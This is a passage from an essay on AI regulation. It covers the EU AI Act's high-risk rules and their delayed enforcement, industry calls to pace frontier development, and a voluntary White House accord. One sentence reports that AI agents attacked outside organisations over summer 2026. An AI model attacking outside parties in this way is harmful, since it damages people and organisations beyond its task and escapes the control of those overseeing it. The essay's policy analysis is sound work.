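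| AI Act's rules on high-risk uses | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Suppliers and users of AI for listed purposes | Check data, keep records, assign human overseers, inform people affected |

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that help authorities grant or reclaim public benefits. Under these rules, the Dutch tax office would have had to consider its model's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and to tell parents that it was using the model. A parent could have asked for an explanation of the model's part in a decision. But the Act wouldn't have changed the rule that let officials reclaim a whole benefit over a missing document. A private landlord's screening program may not be covered, because the list includes credit scoring but doesn't specifically name tenant selection.

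The high-risk rules also reflect Wiener's concern, since they require human overseers who can understand a system's output, override it and stop the system. The legislators evidently thought that protecting people's rights required control of the machine. But they gave that control to the organisation using it, so a rejected applicant still has to persuade someone there to override the decision.

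Europe will enforce its rules on loss of control well before its rules on high-risk uses. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported that an amendment in force since July 2026 had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission had proposed the delay partly because technical standards weren't ready, so the distraction that critics feared may not fully explain it. Older laws also still apply. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful without relying on the AI Act.

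### The dispute over pace

None of these rules limits how fast companies develop more capable models. In July 2026, AI company employees asked for collective limits in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, after AI agents had attacked outside organisations over the summer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whether or not others did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

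These developers share Wiener's fear that machines will become more capable faster than people learn to direct them. Elkus associates that fear with technical remedies, but much of the remedy these developers propose is social. A company that slows down alone loses business to its rivals without making the rivals' models any safer. An engineer worried only about control can therefore still conclude that companies and governments need an agreement.

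Critics object that such an agreement would favor the leading companies. If a team of resident evaluators costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 40% for one with $50 million. An agreement among rivals to slow down can also look like a cartel, and EU competition law expressly mentions agreements that limit technical development. If the public has no part in the agreement, the companies still decide among themselves what pace of development is safe.

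Supporters can reply that the rules need to cover only the most capable models, as the European code does, so most small firms would pay nothing. This helps a start-up that builds on other companies' models, but not one that wants to compete with the leaders. The leaders don't all want a slowdown, either. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that the industry didn't need one, according to ETV Bharat. A warning can be true even if the person giving it would profit from the remedy. We need evidence about the machines to judge whether the fear is justified, though evidence about the market can show who would gain from a particular limit.

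A cap on capability would reduce the leading company's advantage, whereas a limit on the rate of improvement would preserve it. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some capability scale, a rival's scores 80, and both improve by 50% a year. If a regulator caps all models at 100, the leader has to stop and the rival catches up in less than seven months. If the regulator instead halves everyone's rate of improvement to 25%, the rival needs a full year to reach 100, by which time the leader is at 125. People who suspect the companies' motives could therefore support a slowdown but insist on a cap, set by someone independent.

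The agreement that followed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, contained neither. President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed it on 29 September. According to the Associated Press and other outlets, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and sets no legal penalty for companies that ignore it. An auditor can still be useful if the company has to respond to the findings, but an audit of internal controls doesn't require a company to slow down or give the people affected by its products a say. The Australian government, by contrast, responded to the Medicare break-in by announcing mandatory safety standards with criminal penalties.
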